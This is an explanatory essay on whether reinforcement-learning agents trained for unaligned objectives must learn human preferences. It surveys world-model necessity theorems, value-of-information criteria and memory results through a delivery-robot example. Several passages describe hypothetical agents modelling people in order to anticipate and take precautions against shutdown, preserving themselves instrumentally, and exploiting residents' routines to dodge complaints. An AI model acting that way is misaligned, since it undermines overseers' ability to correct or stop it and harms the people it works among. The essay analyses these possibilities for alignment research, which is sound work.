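# Must an AI trained for an unaligned objective learn what humans want?

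## The claim, where it comes from, and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually changes so that its later actions score higher. Designers decide what earns the score, and they tend to pick something easy to count, such as apples collected in a game, parcels delivered or clicks on a web page. None of these is the same as giving people what they want. A training goal that does not itself reward satisfying human preferences is an unaligned objective.

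Some alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems do what humans intend) have argued that a program with an unaligned objective will learn human preferences anyway. Nevan Wichers of Google Research proposed this in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (February 2020). He reasoned that an agent in the real world will probably have to learn human preferences to reach its goal, much as people have to understand one another to reach theirs. He also argued that because humans evolved to represent other people's emotions in their brains, an agent may come to do so as well. But humans evolved among other humans, and an agent may meet few of them in training. Wichers expected an agent to learn nothing about human preferences in an environment without real or simulated humans.

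He then took the idea to AI Safety Camp, a programme for small teams doing research on AI safety, and worked on it there with Riccardo Volpato, Mislav Jurić and Arun Raja. Their write-up, *Extraction of human preferences* (2021), opens with a broader version of the claim. It covers an agent trained for "any objective" in the real world, which the team expected to need knowledge of what humans prefer "in order to do well", because humans live in that world too. The words "any" and "do well" are new. "Do well" makes the claim a matter of degree, since an agent that performs poorly might still collect some apples without learning anything about people. Both works also report experiments, and the results were encouraging in 2020 but mostly not in 2021.

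In August 2020, the researcher John Wentworth made a related claim on different grounds in *Alignment By Default*. He considered systems that only learn to predict and need not act among people. Since people are part of what such a system has to predict, he argued, any model of the world that predicts well enough will contain a model of human values.

### Agents, rewards and world models

The standard vocabulary, as Murphy (2024) sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning*, starts with an agent and its environment. The environment is everything outside the agent that it deals with, people included. At each moment the agent has some information about its situation and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. The rule that turns situations into actions is the agent's policy. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training searches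 for the policy with the largest expected total:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, s is a situation, a is an action, R is the reward function, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes.

Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for each parcel it leaves at the right door. Each situation it faces includes its position, its load and anyone on the pavement. Its policy determines when it turns, waits or drives on. The reward function has no term for pedestrians, so forcing someone into the road does not immediately change the robot's score.

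Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. If the best policy would deliver an average of 50 parcels a day and the robot's policy delivers 44, the robot's regret is 6 parcels a day. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a proportional version, in which an agent with failure rate δ reaches its goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. If the best agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds on at least 81%. In the 2021 wording, "doing well" amounts to having low regret.

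A world model is information that can be used to predict the agent's environment. Richens and colleagues define it narrowly, as an approximation to P(s′ | s, a), the probability that situation s′ follows when the agent takes action a in situation s. For the robot, this would include the chance that a pedestrian steps aside when it rolls forward. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses a looser definition and notes that a world model only needs to capture the aspects of the environment that help with prediction and decisions. An agent also doesn't need a separate component to make predictions. Many training methods adjust the policy directly, and whatever the agent has learned about its surroundings is then implicit in the policy.

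### The argument in four steps

Neither Wichers nor the camp team laid the reasoning out formally. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. People affect how much reward the agent receives.
2. What people do depends on what they prefer.
3. An agent with a model of their preferences can therefore predict them better, choose better actions and earn more reward.
4. Training favours whatever earns more reward, so training produces such a model.

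Suppose the residents of a street dislike finding the robot parked across their driveways. Some drag it out of the way, some complain to the council, and some stop ordering. Each reaction means the robot delivers fewer parcels, even though the reward function doesn't include the residents' annoyance. A robot whose policy reflects which residents mind, and how much, will deliver more. Knowing their preferences is therefore instrumentally useful to the robot, meaning that it helps the robot achieve its own objective.

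Whether the first step holds depends on the environment. It holds for a robot on a public street but not for a program that plays chess against another program. Wichers built a version of his test environment in which the step fails because the agent loses nothing when the simulated human gets angry. He remarked that this agent "has no reason to care" about the human's preferences. Almost everyone would accept the second step as a generality, but people's actions depend only loosely on their preferences, because people also act from habit, by mistake, or without knowing what the robot is doing.

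The argument depends mostly on step 3. A model of preferences raises the reward only if it changes what the agent does and works better than simpler substitutes. A robot that only stored a list of driveways where parking had led to trouble might do nearly as well as one with a model of what the residents care about. Step 4 then requires the training process to find the better policy. Training can instead end with a policy that is good enough, particularly when people interfere so rarely that their interference barely affects the reward.

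### What counts as a human preference

"Human preferences" can mean several things that differ in practice. Behaviour is whatever a person does, including stumbles and habits. A choice is behaviour that takes one available option over another, and economists call the preferences they infer from choices "revealed preferences". A stated wish is what someone says they want. A considered preference is what the person would want on reflection, knowing the relevant facts. One resident might walk the same way to work every morning (behaviour), pay extra for same-day delivery (a choice), and tell the delivery company to keep its robot off the pavement (a stated wish). If she reviewed her bank statements, she might want to order much less (a considered preference).

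The philosopher Iason Gabriel draws similar distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), where he asks which of these an AI system should follow. Following stated wishes can go wrong, as it did for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Choices can also mislead, because people choose things that harm them out of addiction or ignorance, and people with few opportunities may learn to want less than they otherwise would. Choices give reliable information only about situations that people actually face, so they provide little evidence of what people want in emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the more everyday example of a click on a link that neither benefits the person nor reflects their values. Considered preferences avoid some of these faults, but nobody can observe them directly, so anyone who wants to know them has to start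 from what people do and say and then correct for error.

These differences matter to the four steps because the whole argument depends on what people do. It gives an agent a reason to learn whatever predicts human actions that affect its reward, which may well include choices and angry reactions. It gives the agent much less reason to learn a considered preference that nobody acts on. The resident's unexamined wish to order less doesn't change the number of parcels until she examines it, and a robot that gets a point for every parcel would score higher if she never did. So evidence that an agent has learned when people will object is not yet evidence that it has learned what they would want on reflection.

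Wichers uses "human preferences" and "human values" interchangeably. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. If that assumption is wrong, an agent could learn all of people's preferences and still not fully know what they value.

### Activations and probes

To tell whether an agent has learned such a thing, researchers usually look for the information in its internal activations. Most current agents are neural networks, which are layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The robot's network takes in a camera image and outputs an action, and its internal activations are the numbers that the units in between produce. These numbers change with every new input.

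Researchers use a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a fact from the activations. For the robot, they would record the activations at a set of moments and label each moment "resident annoyed" or "resident not annoyed". In the simplest case, the probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. If the score separates annoyed residents from those who aren't annoyed at moments not used in training, the activations contain information about annoyance.

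That conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the target. Here it might detect driveways, since residents near blocked driveways are often annoyed. A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself from information that the network never combined. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the success may owe more to the probe than to the network. Failure is also ambiguous, because the probe may be too weak to find what is there.

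Even a clean success shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it. To find out whether the network does use it, researchers have to intervene, for instance by erasing the information from the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. A change means the information probably mattered, but no change could mean that the network holds a second copy elsewhere.

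A thought experiment in Wentworth's essay helps define "representing". A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so in one sense it would contain all there is to know about their values. Yet nobody could point to where in the simulation those values are. For this claim, a system that represents preferences must hold information about what people want in a form that someone could read out or that the system itself could use. Nobody could read the values out of the molecular simulation unless someone also supplied a way to find them.

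### Representing preferences and adopting them

An agent adopts human preferences when it becomes motivated to satisfy them. Representing them does not guarantee this. A confidence trickster may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's family does, and needs that understanding for the fraud. Similarly, suppose the delivery robot's network represents the fact that one resident always phones the council when she finds her driveway blocked. The robot might leave the driveway clear, or it might block it only while she is at work. Both policies use the same information, and if the second delivers more parcels, training it to deliver parcels will favour that policy.

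Wichers wrote that even an agent at odds with human values would have to understand them to determine when people will shut it down, "so it can take precautions". The passage supports the claim that agents learn about people, but it gives no reason to expect that they will use this knowledge well.

In 2020, Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple, locatable representation of human values. If they did, he put the chance that further training would then produce a system that pursues those values at only 10 to 20%. He put the chance of both steps happening at about 10% in the short term. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can consistently think an AI is likely to learn human values and unlikely to adopt them.

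### "Must", "usually" and "when it pays"

The strength of the claim also varies. In its necessity form, the claim is that no agent can do well without representing human preferences, so a single capable agent without such a representation would refute it. Richens and colleagues prove a necessity result about world models in general: any agent that keeps its regret low across a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not reveal any such model, even when the agent is optimal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the necessity result to partially observed environments and to less general agents. These theorems are about predicting what will happen next, and they leave open whether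 a model of what people will do next has to contain what they want.

Wichers and the camp team wrote "probably", which suggests a weaker claim about what training usually produces. A few counterexamples would not refute that claim. Testing it requires a fair sample of realistic environments, and neither work includes one.

An even weaker claim is that agents learn human preferences when doing so benefits them. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2026) give an example of this pattern from game theory in *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma*. In their model, a population of agents plays a game in which some strategies involve reasoning about other players' beliefs and intentions. Those strategies evolve and prevail provided that the agents have limited rationality and are uncertain about larger future gains. Such a conditional claim is easy to defend, but it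 is not very informative until someone specifies the conditions and how often real training meets them.

The claim interested alignment researchers because, if it were true, they might be able to extract a trained agent's knowledge of what humans want and use it to make a better reward than the one its designers first wrote down. Wichers expected such a reward to generalise better than one learned from human feedback alone, since an agent sees far more states of the world than people could label.

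There are two objections to the claim. The first is that an agent needs to learn only what changes its best action, which may leave out most of what people want. The second is that an agent can predict people without representing their preferences, because it can rely on regularities in their behaviour and because, as Gabriel notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well.

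## The case that any capable agent must model the people around it

The most direct argument for the claim comes from Wichers, who argues that even an agent at odds with human values has to understand them to predict when people will shut it down. The argument assumes only that the agent can't pursue its objective once someone has switched it off, which is true of nearly every objective. The agent doesn't have to mean well, and its reward function doesn't have to include anything about people.

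The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this premise in general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. For the delivery robot, this reason could be strong. If it expects to deliver 50 parcels a day for another 1,000 days, permanent shutdown would prevent 50,000 deliveries. A single act with a 1% risk of permanent shutdown would therefore reduce its expected deliveries by 500, or ten days' work, which is far more than it loses when a resident drags it off her driveway.

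The risk of shutdown also gives an agent a reason to learn more than a list of past reactions. The robot can learn by trial and error which driveways to avoid, because each mistake loses only a few parcels and it can try again. It can't learn to avoid permanent shutdown this way once it is at work, although designers can restart it after every shutdown in training. To foresee that a council will withdraw it for frightening a child, when no council has yet done so, the robot has to generalise from what it has seen of people's wishes and fears. A model of what people care about would help with that more than a record of which streets had caused trouble.

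### Knowledge as a means to most goals

Shutdown is one case of a wider pattern that Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some things are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, and he counts many kinds of information among them. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected result of the agent's best decisions. This value is never negative, since the agent can always ignore the information. Facts about people should often be useful to an agent that works among them.

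Bostrom attached several caveats. Information that will never affect a decision has no value in these models. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, as when the robot's operator sends it a list of streets to avoid. Knowledge also takes effort to acquire and space to store, so an agent may be better off with less of it. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. A robot that drives one empty corridor for years would similarly need little knowledge.

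Bostrom's argument also concerns agents that can recognise what would serve their goals, and he expects more intelligent agents to do so more often. A trained policy may not reason about its goals at all, in which case it would learn the useful knowledge only if training favoured it. So Bostrom gives a reason to expect that capable agents in varied surroundings will know a good deal about people, but he doesn't prove that an agent without such knowledge must do badly.

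### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt at a proof comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anything that controls a system has to model it. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that the paper has more than 1,700 citations. If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", a robot that made deliveries reliably on a busy street would have to contain a model of the people there.

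In their setting, the system produces an event s, the regulator responds with r, and the two together determine an outcome z. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more scattered. An optimal regulator is one that makes it as small as possible.

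The proof is short. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the likelier outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one response and drop the others without raising the entropy. It then follows a fixed rule, r = h(s), which assigns one response to each event. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

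But the rule can be constant. A robot that never leaves the depot delivers zero parcels every day, whatever the residents do. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero and the robot is an optimal regulator. Its rule assigns "stay put" to every event in the street, which makes the robot a model of the street by the theorem's definition. The example depends partly on the use of entropy, which is low for any predictable outcome, good or bad, but more on the weak definition of a model. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, which they don't consider meaningful evidence of a model. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they regarded those as unnecessarily complex.

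Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem by changing both definitions. Their good regulator keeps itself and its environment within a chosen set of acceptable states indefinitely if it starts in a suitable one. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as sensory input arrives. This covers many more systems than the original theorem, but the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the agent. Someone could truthfully describe the robot as having beliefs about the residents even if its network held no information about what they want.

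### How an agent's choices reveal its world model

Constant policies work because the task is so easy. Richens and colleagues rule them out by requiring the agent to be competent at many different goals, each with several steps. They build every goal from sub-goals, which are situations or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. "Reach Elm Street, then have the pedestrian step aside, then reach the door" has three sub-goals, so its depth is 3. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine or find an engineer".

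The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. For every goal up to some depth n, its failure rate relative to the best possible agent must be at most δ. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or network architecture, and it doesn't require the agent to be rational in any wider sense.

The proof infers an agent's predictions from its choices. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the probability that a pedestrian steps aside when a robot rolls forward. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet either by turning left first and having pedestrians step aside at most k times in 25 encounters, or by turning right first and having them step aside more than k times. The robot's first turn is in effect a bet on how often people will step aside. Each encounter must start from the same situation with the same action, so the robot can't affect the count.

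The researcher repeats this for each k from 0 to 25. The best possible agent bets on "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" at the median number of successes. If P is 0.6, it switches at k = 15, which gives an estimate of 15/25 = 0.6. A worse agent may choose the wrong bet when the two are nearly equal, but it must still switch close to the median. With a failure rate of 0.5, it has to switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate is between 0.56 and 0.64.

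Repeating the procedure for every situation, action and result recovers the agent's whole world model, in the narrow sense of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a). The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it does not require looking inside the network or labelling examples, as training a probe would. Someone can therefore read out these probabilities, but that does not mean the agent uses them to plan, and Richens and colleagues do not claim that it does.

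The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each encounter takes two sub-goals and the first turn takes one more, so 25 encounters make a goal of depth 51. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45. If pedestrians step aside half the time, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, so the estimate must lie between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one has δ = 0.9, and the same error limit applies to it at depth 451.

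Richens and colleagues tried the method in a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error was 0.171 after 500 steps, with goals of depth 10. After 10,000 steps, it was 0.034 at depth 50 and stayed at about 0.031 beyond depth 200. Most of the remaining error was probably the agents' own, since 10,000 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs allow only about 100 observations of each.

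The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the estimates were accurate because average regret was low. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) later proved a version of the theorem that requires only low average regret. The experiment is weaker evidence that agents need a world model, because its agents used a method that learns an explicit model and plans with it. The simulated world also contained no people.

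### Rare responses, including shutdown

The guarantee is much weaker for unlikely events. If P is 0.01, the bound with n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.021, or roughly twice the probability. Suppose a pedestrian has a 1% chance of pressing the robot's off switch in an encounter. There is then a 78% chance that nobody presses it in 25 encounters, so "never" is a better bet than "at least once". Even a perfect agent therefore makes the same choices in this test as it would if nobody ever pressed the switch, and the procedure estimates the probability as zero. An error bound of half the true probability would require an agent competent at goals of depth 881.

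So an agent can meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned about the event Wichers had in mind. In the earlier example, a 1% risk of shutdown reduced the robot's expected output by ten days' work, which was only 1% of the total. A failure rate of 0.1 permits a much larger loss than that.

Repeated risks are harder to ignore. If the robot faces a 1% risk of shutdown every day, it has only a 37% chance of still working after 100 days. An agent that reliably completes projects lasting 100 days must either know about the risk or happen to avoid it. This is why depth matters so much in the theorem, and why the shutdown argument is more convincing for agents with long projects than for those with short tasks.

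The theorem covers only shutdowns that someone later reverses. It assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state of the environment to any other, and an agent that is permanently shut down can't leave that state. The argument from self-preservation still applies to permanent shutdown, but without the mathematical guarantee.

### People as part of the environment

The theorem treats people as part of the environment. The next state s′ might include a door opening, a lift arriving, a pedestrian stepping aside or a resident phoning the council. If the agent is competent at enough goals that involve those human responses, its policy must contain estimates of how likely each response is after each of its actions. This result is stronger than the four-step argument because it shows that an agent with sufficiently broad competence already has a predictive model, however it acquired its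 skills.

The requirement of broad competence limits how much this helps the original claim. An agent with an unaligned objective may have only one goal, such as collecting apples, so nobody can give it either-or goals. A demanding objective could plausibly supply some breadth, because it contains many smaller tasks. To deliver parcels, the robot has to cross roads, get through crowds and find someone to open a gate. The proof needs only a small selection of all possible goals, but that selection has to include goals that test the human response in question. If no delivery ever depends on whether residents would rather have their parcels in the evening, the robot can deliver them competently without knowing that.

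The theorem exempts agents that pursue only immediate outcomes because they need to know which action works best, but not how well it works. For example, if pedestrians step aside equally often whatever a robot does, every action is equally good for the next step. Any policy is then optimal, so the robot's choices don't show whether people step aside 5% or 95% of the time. Nayebi points out that this is also where the good regulator theorem goes wrong, since constant policies can be enough for immediate control but fail once a task requires several coordinated steps.

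Two more assumptions fit people badly. The first version of the theorem requires the agent to observe the full state of its environment, and nobody can observe the full state of another person. If the state includes a resident's annoyance, the robot can see it and has nothing to infer. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't require the robot to know about it. The theorem also requires the probabilities to stay the same over time, but residents get used to robots or lose patience with them. A description of the street that included those changes would again have to include things the robot can't see.

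Finally, the theorem guarantees only predictions of what people will do, and these need not reveal what causes what. Richens and colleagues note that if two variables change together, the transition probabilities are almost always compatible with either one causing the other. The robot could predict that a resident will become annoyed and phone the council at the same moment without learning that she phones because she is annoyed.

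An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) comes closer to such reasons. It shows that an agent must learn an approximate causal model if it keeps its regret low when the environment itself changes in many ways. Suppose the council replaces its phone line with an app. A robot that had learned only that blocked driveways precede phone calls would not expect complaints through the app. It could predict them if it had learned that annoyed people complain by whatever means they have. If preferences are among the causes of what people do, this theorem is probably the best theoretical support for the claim that capable agents learn them. It applies only to agents that cope with a wide range of such changes, and only to causes that those changes make relevant.

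### Hidden states and random choices

Richens and colleagues considered agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances and can observe their whole environment. In February 2026, Santiago Cifuentes of Dovetail Research removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Random choices make an agent harder to read, because it can split its first move between the two bets. Nayebi gives a formula for how far this can go:

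δ = w × |u₁ − u₂| / max(u₁, u₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the chances that each bet succeeds, and w is the probability that the agent picks the worse one. If the bets succeed 90% and 10% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 can pick the worse one at most about 11% of the time, so its choices still show that it prefers the better bet. Cifuentes's proof requires a failure rate below 0.5 because an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin succeeds at least half as often as the best agent could, even though its choices reveal no preference.

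His error bound is also looser. With m encounters,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m

where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ). For 25 encounters and δ = 0.1, L is about 0.81. The maximum error for a response that occurs half the time rises from 0.105 to about 0.19. For a response with a 1% chance it rises from 0.021 to about 0.087, nearly nine times the probability itself. Allowing for randomness therefore extends the theorem to more realistic agents but weakens what it guarantees about rare human reactions.

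Another of his results reduces the competence required. The original either-or goal for 25 encounters lists every possible order of successes and failures, more than 33 million in all. Cifuentes shows that two alternatives are enough, such as "people step aside three times running, or they refuse five times running". For agents that don't randomise, the error from these simpler goals also shrinks faster as depth increases.

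The extension to hidden states covers environments that the agent sees only in part, which the case about people seems to need, but it still defines goals by the true state of the environment, including what the agent can't see. The robot might have to bet on whether a resident will be annoyed more than ten times, even though it never observes her annoyance and can't tell whether it has won. An agent that did well at such bets would have to know how likely its actions are to annoy her. Designers rarely set goals of this kind, because they can't observe annoyance either.

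Cifuentes acknowledges that the result can fail when goals refer only to observations. In the extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent, it can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states. He adds that the result might also fail if the agent lost reward for taking longer. His proof relies on an agent that moves at random after its first choice until it reaches the right situation, which would take too long for a delivery robot.

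Nayebi attributes this trouble to hidden states. When an agent sees only part of its environment, several hidden states may fit the same observation, and different hidden processes can produce identical behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. Suppose one resident moves the robot off her driveway because it annoys her, and another moves his because he thinks it is stuck. If both then act the same way in every situation the robot meets, no goal about observable events will require the robot to tell their motives apart. Nayebi and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) both argue that an agent in such an environment must still remember whatever its goals require it to predict, but no theorem of this type can show that it must draw distinctions that don't affect its goals.

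## The case that an agent need learn only what changes its best action

The robot loses nothing by confusing those two residents, and the first objection to the claim generalises this point. Most of what people want makes no difference to the best way of collecting apples or delivering parcels, so an agent could get the best possible score while knowing very little about human preferences, and in some environments nothing. This is an objection to step 3 of the four-step argument, the assumption that a model of people's preferences leads to better actions.

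### Value of information

Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, express the value of information, which Bostrom's argument also relied on, as a difference between two best scores:

VoI(X) = max E[U], if the agent observes X before acting − max E[U], if it does not

Here X is the fact in question, U is the total reward, and each maximum is over the policies available to the agent. In their simplest example, X is a fair coin and the agent earns 1 point for matching it. An agent that sees the coin can always score 1, while one that doesn't averages 0.5 whatever it does, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

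A fact can greatly affect the reward and still have no value in this sense. Suppose the agent earned 1 point if a coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, whatever the agent did. The coin would determine its whole score, but knowing the result in advance would be worth nothing. A resident's mood might similarly determine how much reward the robot gets, but the robot would gain nothing from knowing her mood if it couldn't change its actions in response.

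### Facts that other observations make redundant

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for whether a fact can have value that requires only a diagram of what affects what. Suppose a resident dislikes having the robot on her drive, so she parks her car across the entrance every morning, and this slows the delivery. With an arrow for each direct effect, the diagram is

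preference → behaviour → reward ← robot's action

If the robot sees the car before it chooses a route, learning why she parked there won't help, because her preference affects the reward only through the car's position. If the robot can't see the car, knowing her preference might help, because it is a clue to where the car will be.

The general version of this idea is d-separation. A set of observations d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. An observation blocks a path when it lies in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or is a common cause (A ← B → C). A common effect (A → B ← C) blocks the path unless someone observes B or a consequence of B. For example, a resident might phone the council because the robot annoyed her or because there is a pothole outside. Potholes are normally no evidence of whether she was annoyed, but if the robot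 knows that she phoned, finding a pothole makes it less likely that she was.

In symbols, a fact X cannot help with a decision D if

X ⊥ U_D | O ∪ {D}

where ⊥ means "is d-separated from", U_D is the part of the reward that the decision can influence, and O is everything else the agent observes before deciding. So a fact can help only if it still bears on the reward once the agent's other observations and its action are taken into account. Everitt and colleagues prove that a fact that fails this test has zero value whatever the numbers are. They also prove that for any fact that passes, some choice of numbers makes it valuable, though the numbers in a particular case may not.

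Their example is a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict new students' grades. There, a student's race affects which high school they attended, which affects the quality of their education and so their grade. If the model already has the high school as an input, adding race doesn't improve its predictions. But the best predictions still vary with race, because they depend on the high school. If the university removes the high school from the inputs, the predictions no longer depend on race, but adding race would now improve them.

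The same holds for preferences. A robot that only reacts to parked cars and signs may still treat residents differently according to what they want, so the different treatment doesn't show that it represents their wants. If those clues disappear, knowing what residents want becomes more useful to the robot.

An agent can observe behaviour instead of learning preferences only if the behaviour comes before its decision. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) points out that an agent can't observe the effects of a decision before making it. The robot can see a car that was parked before it arrived, but not a complaint about something it hasn't done yet. People's preferences can therefore be worth knowing when people will react to the agent, unless earlier observations already predict the reaction. Most of the interference that the original argument relies on is a reaction to the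 agent, such as dragging the robot away, cancelling orders or switching it off.

Van Merwijk and colleagues extend the test to agents that make several decisions. Their procedure deletes an observation that can't help with its decision, then rechecks the others, because one deletion can make another observation useless. It repeats this until it finds no more observations to delete. The result applies to any agent that remembers its earlier observations and decisions, and to some that forget. This extension makes the test relevant to long tasks, but the test still doesn't measure how much a fact is worth. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams do not show the relative strength of different incentives, so working out a fact's worth in the example requires numbers.

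### Apples and a fence

In an example with invented numbers, an agent collects apples worth 10 points near someone's house. With probability p = 0.5 the person is strict and takes back apples worth L = 8 points. Otherwise the person is tolerant and takes none. "Strict" and "tolerant" describe what the person chooses to do, which may differ from what they say or would want on reflection. The agent can give up c points to build a fence that stops anyone from taking apples.

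Suppose building the fence lowers the agent's score by 2 points. An agent that doesn't know the person's type scores 8 with a fence and averages 6 without one, so it builds the fence. An agent that knows the type builds the fence only against a strict person, so it scores 8 half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 9. Knowing the person's type therefore raises the agent's average score by 1 point.

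| Cost of the fence | Best average score without knowing | Best average score when knowing | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The general formula is

VoI = min(pL, c) − p × min(L, c)

When the fence takes very few points to build, the agent can build it whoever the person is, and not knowing the person's type only means that the fence is unnecessary half the time. When the fence takes 8 points or more, the apples it saves are never worth more than the points spent. The agent then gets 10 points with one type of person and 2 with the other, but it does the same thing either way. The graphical test can't distinguish these cases because the diagram is the same however many points the fence takes.

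The cost of the fence, c, is a rough measure of the agent's power over the person, with a lower cost meaning more power. Knowledge of people is worth most at middling power, where the agent can protect itself but loses a lot if it does so needlessly. The value of that knowledge peaks when c = pL, where it equals p(1 − p)L, or 2 points in the example. If only one person in a hundred were strict, the value would never exceed 0.08 points, because an agent that treated everyone as tolerant would rarely be wrong.

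The effect on performance varies just as much. When a fence costs 0.2, an agent that ignores the person's type still gets 99% of the best possible score. At a cost of 2 it gets 89%, and at 4 it gets 75%. An agent with a permitted failure rate of 0.1 could therefore ignore the person's type only when the fence costs 0.2.

The calculation measures the value of knowing one person's type for an agent that already has the right default. But the right default depends on how many people are strict and how much they take. This is also knowledge about people, at least in the sense that the policy reflects it, and leaving it out understates the case for the claim. When the fence costs only 0.2, however, building it is the best default whenever more than 2.5% of people are strict, so the agent hardly needs to know the proportion.

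### When an agent must remember whom it is dealing with

A person's type is usually hidden, and an agent that discovers it has to remember it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (June 2026) proves when such memory is unavoidable. The agent acts in one of a family of "domains", which are versions of an environment that respond differently to the same actions, and it isn't told which one it is in. In the apple example, the strict person and the tolerant person are two domains.

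Two domains are control-equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both, for every goal and in every state. If a fence costs 9, the strict person and the tolerant person are control-equivalent, because leaving the apples unfenced is best with either person. An agent does not need to distinguish between such people, no matter how much their wishes differ.

Even when two domains aren't control-equivalent, the agent may not need to tell them apart. Suppose building the fence lowers the agent's score by 0.2 points, and a policy that loses 0.2 points counts as near-optimal. Leaving the apples unfenced is then near-optimal only with the tolerant person, but building the fence is near-optimal with both, so the agent can always build it without keeping track of which person it has met.

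The theorem therefore covers only domains that demand incompatible actions in the same state. It concerns an agent whose shortfall from the best possible score is less than

ε₀ = ½ × ρ × γ^T × ε_gap

in every domain. Here ρ is the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the state in question. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, T is the latest step at which the agent arrives, and ε_gap is the least it can lose by choosing the wrong action there. Such an agent's memory must differ, at least statistically, between the two domains when it reaches that state.

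If building a fence loses the agent 2 points, the wrong action loses it 2 points with a tolerant person and 6 with a strict one, so ε_gap is 2. If the agent always faces the decision (ρ = 1) and there is no discounting for delay (T = 0), the threshold is 1 point. If building the fence loses it only 0.2 points, the threshold is 0.1. An agent that always builds this fence loses 0.2 points with tolerant people, which is above the threshold. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the agent must remember anything, even though it scores at least 98% of the best possible with either type.

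Setting T to 0 simplifies the arithmetic, but an agent that had to choose at its first step would have had no chance to learn the person's type. It would need earlier experience, and that delay lowers the threshold. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a decision at step 100, the threshold for the fence that costs 2 falls from 1 to about 0.37.

The theorem's threshold of 1 is also conservative. At a cost of 2, the best an agent without memory can do is build the fence at random 75% of the time, which gives an expected loss of 1.5 with each type. Any agent that loses less than 1.5 with both must therefore remember something. The theorem also shows that if an agent loses at most 0.5 with each type, someone who could read its memory could identify the person's type at least 75% of the time, assuming both types are equally common.

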